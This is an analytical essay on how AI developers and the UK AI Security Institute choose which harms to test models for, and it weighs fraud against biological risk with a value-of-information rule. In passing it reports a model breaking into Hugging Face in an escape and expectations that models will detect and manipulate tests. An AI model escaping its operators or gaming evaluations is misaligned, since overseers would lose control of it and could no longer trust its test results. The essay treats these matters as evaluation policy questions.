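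The McNamara fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, who judged progress largely by figures such as the number of enemy dead. In the early 1970s the pollster Daniel Yankelovich described the fallacy in four steps: people measure what is easy to measure, ignore the rest or give it an arbitrary number, presume the rest isn't important, and finally act as if it didn't exist.

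The drunk man searching under the streetlight still knows that his keys are in the park, and would look there if he had a torch. A biology evaluator makes the same error by giving a model a quiz because a laboratory trial takes too long, even though the open question is what happens in the laboratory. Someone who commits the McNamara fallacy no longer believes the park is worth searching. An evaluator commits it by removing a danger from the list because no test for it exists, and then treating its absence from the list as a sign that it is minor.

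Evaluators can also make the opposite error and neglect a harm because it is familiar, even when there are good statistics on it. Fraud is so common that evaluators may assume it is someone else's job, and each theft is too small to meet a threshold meant for catastrophes.

### What each error predicts

"Easy to measure" can mean that the victims are easy to count or that the model's skill is easy to score. Evaluators who chose harms by counting victims would put fraud near the top of their list, while those who chose by ease of scoring would prefer subjects with exam questions and automatic marking, such as biology and programming.

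Evaluators committing the McNamara fallacy would leave dangers that are hard to test out of their programmes and give reasons to do with measurement. If they were instead neglecting familiar harms, they would leave out fraud and cite severity or novelty.

Testing for hacking is consistent with all of these explanations, because hacking is common, easy to test and potentially catastrophic. Harms with only some of those features are more informative, and OpenAI had to make decisions about several of them in 2025.

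### What OpenAI dropped and postponed

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework that April, it removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked. OpenAI said that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them need solutions at the level of society, such as ways to show where a picture came from. Persuasion is fairly easy to test, since researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after they talk to a model, so OpenAI would have kept it if it had chosen risks only by how easy they are to measure.

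Nuclear weapons, by contrast, undoubtedly pose a severe enough risk, but OpenAI moved them to a list of "research categories", which it studies without fully tracking. It explained that building a working weapon takes classified knowledge, so researchers cannot fully study the risk outside classified settings. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

The company also moved long-range autonomy into its research categories. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The company considered its account of how this ability could cause severe harm too immature. It explained that some research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously.

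These two decisions resemble the early steps of the McNamara fallacy but not the later ones, since OpenAI did not call either danger unimportant. It promised to work on tests for both and continued to check that its models refuse to help build nuclear weapons. Because of the concern about autonomy, any model that reached a danger threshold in a tracked category would also need a report on safeguards against misalignment.

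Postponing tests for a danger can still be risky. Fifteen months later, the behaviour of the model that broke into Hugging Face came close to meeting OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. A formal test might have led the company to monitor that model more closely. It might also have made no difference, since OpenAI had already foreseen this kind of escape.

OpenAI made AI self-improvement its own tracked category, although it had not harmed anyone. The company considered the risk plausible, new and possibly irreversible, and had separate tests for it.

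OpenAI also gives biological tests priority over chemical ones and uses the biological results as indicators for both, because a biological attack could do more damage. Chemical weapons have a longer record of real victims, including those of the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground. In this case, OpenAI gave more weight to the possible size of the harm than to how often it had happened.

A danger thus had to be severe enough to be considered, which ruled out persuasion. Some severe dangers, such as nuclear weapons, were then held back because they were hard to measure. Neither criterion takes into account how many people a harm has already hurt.

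### Four programmes compared

OpenAI has promised to revise these rules, but as recently as May 2026 it called them the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has changed more often. The July 2026 version (Anthropic, 2026) sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in positions of trust, and one for AI that automates research.

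The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has thresholds for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute, which sells no models, has a wider brief. When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, the government listed fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns and announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

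| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Thresholds and tests | Thresholds and tests | Threshold and tests | Tests |
| Hacking | Thresholds and tests | Tests, but no threshold in its own policy | Threshold and tests | Tests |
| Automated AI research | Thresholds and tests | Threshold and tests | Thresholds and tests | Tests of long software tasks |
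| Loss of control | Provisional tiers | Threshold and tests | Exploratory thresholds | Tests |
| Manipulation | Mainly monitoring after release | Threshold and tests | Threshold and tests | Experiments with people |
| Fraud by people using AI | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | Research with the Home Office |

None of the three companies has a threshold for fraud, the harm with the most victims. The only organisation with a fraud team is a government body that works with the ministry responsible for crime. This is better explained by evaluators neglecting familiar harms than by their preferring harms that are easy to count.

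Anthropic also tests for some harms that have no threshold. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, it tested whether the model would misuse programming and computer-control tools on request, and whether it could run an influence campaign by itself. For Opus 5, Anthropic added a set of longer conversations about elections, in which the model gave fewer bad or borderline answers than its predecessor. Both kinds of misuse were already happening. These tests fall outside the policy's four thresholds, so a poor result need not trigger the measures attached to those thresholds.

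Anthropic is open about one choice that looks like the streetlight effect. It names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields where automated research could threaten international security, but for now it tests only AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess". Its other reasons are that AI research probably suits the models' current strengths and that progress there could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

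Other parts of the same policy suggest that Anthropic does not commit the McNamara fallacy of dismissing whatever it can't measure. Anthropic kept its threshold for misaligned AI even though it expects models to become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also kept its threshold for automated research, revising it in April 2026 and again in July, despite admitting that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

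### One large incident or many small ones

The size of a harm depends partly on how people divide it into events. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines systemic risk as including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". These numbers match California's definition of catastrophe. The $1 billion threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework, but the damage has to come from one event.

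Suppose 10,000 gangs each used a model to steal an extra $1 million a year. Together they would take $10 billion, ten times the $1 billion in OpenAI's definition, but each gang would take only a thousandth of the $1 billion. If one gang committed all the thefts through a single automated network, the same $10 billion might count as one incident, though the victims would be no worse off.

Lukosiute and colleagues criticise company frameworks for this focus on single events. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, cost at most about $10 billion. They estimate that ordinary cybercrime costs far more than that every year through many small attacks. They argue that a rise in the total could be a systemic risk, because it would strain defenders and reduce trust in digital services.

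OpenAI introduces the single incident with the word "including", which makes it an example rather than a strict limit. The second of OpenAI's three tiers for hacking also covers models that can automate existing attacks and increase their volume, so high-volume hacking can count as severe.

Fraud is harder to categorise. The loss-of-control category covers a model that commits theft or extortion on its own, but not a person who steals with a model's help. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which could describe a romance scam, but its examples are about elections and public opinion. OpenAI also thinks monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing before release.

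The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four kinds of risk as OpenAI's document but can be interpreted more broadly. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its effects on the public, without a fixed threshold for deaths or financial losses. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the Code's phrase "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" could cover AI that multiplies small attacks.

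That reading would cover more hacking but not necessarily more fraud, because routine phishing is not very sophisticated and a romance scammer doesn't need to attack a computer. A regulator who wanted companies to test for mass fraud would have a better argument under the Code's provisions on harmful manipulation, though even those would not clearly require the tests.

Legal definitions influence what companies put in writing. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the word "catastrophic" only for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. California's numbers appear in a separate framework that Anthropic wrote for the state's law. Anthropic says this framework covers sabotage by AI, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and hacking, but the voluntary policy has no threshold for hacking.

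### Easy tests of difficult subjects

A company that decides to test for biological weapons risks must still choose between question-based tests and laboratory studies. OpenAI divides its tests into "scalable evaluations", which run automatically, and "deep dives", which include laboratory studies and attacks by human experts. It runs the automatic tests on every model covered by the framework. If the scores stay below levels set in advance, OpenAI's safety advisers may decide not to test further. The company adopted this system because it was releasing models more often.

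Anthropic has faced the same pressure. Until October 2024 it aimed to carry out a full assessment every three months. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more thorough tests and better methods. This is unusually direct evidence that a timetable, rather than the nature of the danger, determined how evaluators spent their time.

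A quiz can be a reasonable first filter. Models do better on written tests than novices do in a laboratory with the models' help, so a quiz is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger it covers. The greater risk is that nobody thought to include a relevant skill in the quiz.

Published tests also tend to cover what is convenient to test. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81%) used prepared questions to look for known types of failure. Another 33 looked for new forms of a known problem, and only two looked for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The researchers describe typical test questions as "optimized for ease of measurement".

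In 166 of the tests (79%), the main result was a pass or failure rate, which counts a mildly harmful answer the same as a very dangerous one. Just 36 tests distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those came with a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues calculate that two systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in the risk they pose in use, depending on how often real users make the requests in question.

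This is good evidence of the streetlight effect within subjects, but the review covers only published benchmarks, not the private tests that companies run before a release. A "known" failure also need not involve an observed harm. A virology quiz, for example, uses prepared questions about a harm that is still hypothetical. The 81% figure therefore does not show that evaluators prefer harms that have already happened.

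*The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a talk by a philosopher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, applies the idea to another kind of test. Researchers often describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. The talk argues that the answers are a poor guide to how an AI agent built on the same model would behave, because the agent gets different information and can take real actions. Such tests also assume that a model can accurately predict its own behaviour.

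Companies have begun to correct this. Anthropic's test of influence campaigns has the model act rather than describe what it would do, and its election tests go beyond a single question. But the newer tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them. A version of Mythos 5.1 trained not to refuse requests scored in the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for manipulation, but the company treated this result with caution because the test was simulated and appeared to be saturated. A better test would probably need real people, and would take longer and cost more.

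It can also be unclear how an easy-to-run test relates to the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared several companies' frameworks. It found no clear link between thresholds and particular tests or scores in one framework, whose danger levels are called High and Critical, as OpenAI's are. An outsider who sees a model's quiz result therefore cannot tell how close the model is to the threshold.

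Most of this evidence fits the idea that two biases operate at once. Companies tend to choose unprecedented harms as subjects because their rules emphasise severity, and then tend to test for them with quizzes because quizzes are convenient. However, difficulty of measurement also affected the choice of subjects when OpenAI postponed work on nuclear weapons and autonomy.

### Reasons that need no bias

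Companies may have good reasons to leave fraud out of their pre-release tests. Banks, police forces and phone companies already work on it, and a bank can sometimes recover stolen money. Far fewer organisations work on preventing a novice from building a virus, and nobody can reverse an epidemic. An evaluator's time may do more good where fewer people are working. However, reported losses to internet crime keep rising, so the institutions responsible for fraud may not have it under control.

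Developers may also already know what a test would show. After the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, a company hardly needs to test whether its model can befriend a stranger by text, and would learn more from testing whether its safeguards detect this behaviour.

Monitoring may also work better than testing for scams, since individual scam messages look innocent. A high cut-off can be deliberate. OpenAI says it set one so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic says other policies and research cover harms that its scaling policy leaves out.

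These explanations are plausible, and outsiders could check some of them with the right data. A company that relied on monitoring to control fraud would want to know how many scam networks it found, how long each had run and how much money victims lost. Published misuse reports don't give these totals, so outsiders can't tell whether another team is handling fraud or no one is paying it much attention.

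Within biology, evaluators prefer quizzes because they are cheap and fast, not for the reasons above. Cost and speed can be legitimate reasons. A cheap test that gives a useful answer before release may be better than an excellent one whose results arrive eight months later.

### When a test is worth running

An evaluator with a month to spare can ask whether a particular test is worth its cost, without first deciding which bias is worse. Decision theorists call the relevant quantity the value of information. In its simplest form, the rule is:

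*Run the test if q × L > C*

*q* is the chance that the result will change the decision. *L* is the loss the changed decision would avoid, minus any new losses it causes, such as blocked requests from honest users. *C* is the cost of the test, including any delay to the release. Under this rule, a test that cannot change the decision has no value, however severe the harm.

In one invented example, a developer runs week-long scam conversations with volunteers to find out whether a new filter would detect the scams. In another, a developer runs a laboratory trial with novices to find out whether its biological safeguards need to be stricter.

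| | Fraud test | Biological test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test (*C*) | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Harm the model would add in a year | 0.1% of $200 billion, or $200 million | A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion epidemic, or $100 million |
| Share that the new safeguard would prevent | 25% | 50% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Chance of changing the decision (*q*) | 10% | 10% |
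| Value of the test (*q × L*) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Value divided by cost | 10 | 2.5 |

The $200 billion is GovAI's rough estimate of what individuals worldwide lose to cybercrime each year, and the $2 million is close to what Active Site spent. The other figures are guesses. The fraud filter prevents only a quarter of the added harm because many scammers would switch to another company's model.

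These figures justify running both tests, but a team that could afford only one would choose the fraud test. That ranking depends heavily on the added chance of an epidemic. If it were 1 in 100,000, the biological test would be worth a quarter of its cost. At 1 in 1,000, it would be worth 25 times its cost and would easily come first. The fraud figure is uncertain too, since nobody has measured how much a new model adds to fraud.

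The rule is more useful when the evaluator starts from a test's cost and works out how much added harm would justify it. The fraud test pays for itself if the model would add more than 0.01%, or $20 million a year, to individuals' losses. The biological test pays for itself if the model would add more than a 1 in 25,000 chance of the epidemic. An evaluator who is unsure whether the added chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 can still justify the test, because both figures are above that threshold.

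The value of *q* deserves as much attention as the size of the harm. If the developer would keep its biological safeguards unchanged whatever a trial of 150 people found, then *q* is close to zero and running the trial to guide that decision wastes money. The developer could raise *q* by making the trial larger, or by committing in advance to what it would do after each possible result.

A fraud test can fail in the same way. Testing whether a model can write a charming message is easy, but the answer is already known and wouldn't change any decision, as with a saturated quiz. Testing a filter is more likely to affect a decision, because existing filters have done badly against romance scams. The main practical objection to choosing tests because they are easy is that their results may not be able to change any decision.

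A test result can also lead a developer to relax a safeguard. In that case *L* is the benefit to honest users minus any added risk. Biologists, for example, would benefit if their questions were no longer sent to a weaker model. A company that counts only the disasters it might prevent will undervalue tests that could show that a safeguard is unnecessary.

In both examples, the public bears most of the loss. If a developer expected to bear only 1% of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, each test would be worth $50,000 to the developer. That is a tenth of the cost of the fraud test and a fortieth of the cost of the biological one, so a developer that considered only its own interests would run neither, while a government institute that counted the whole loss would run both.
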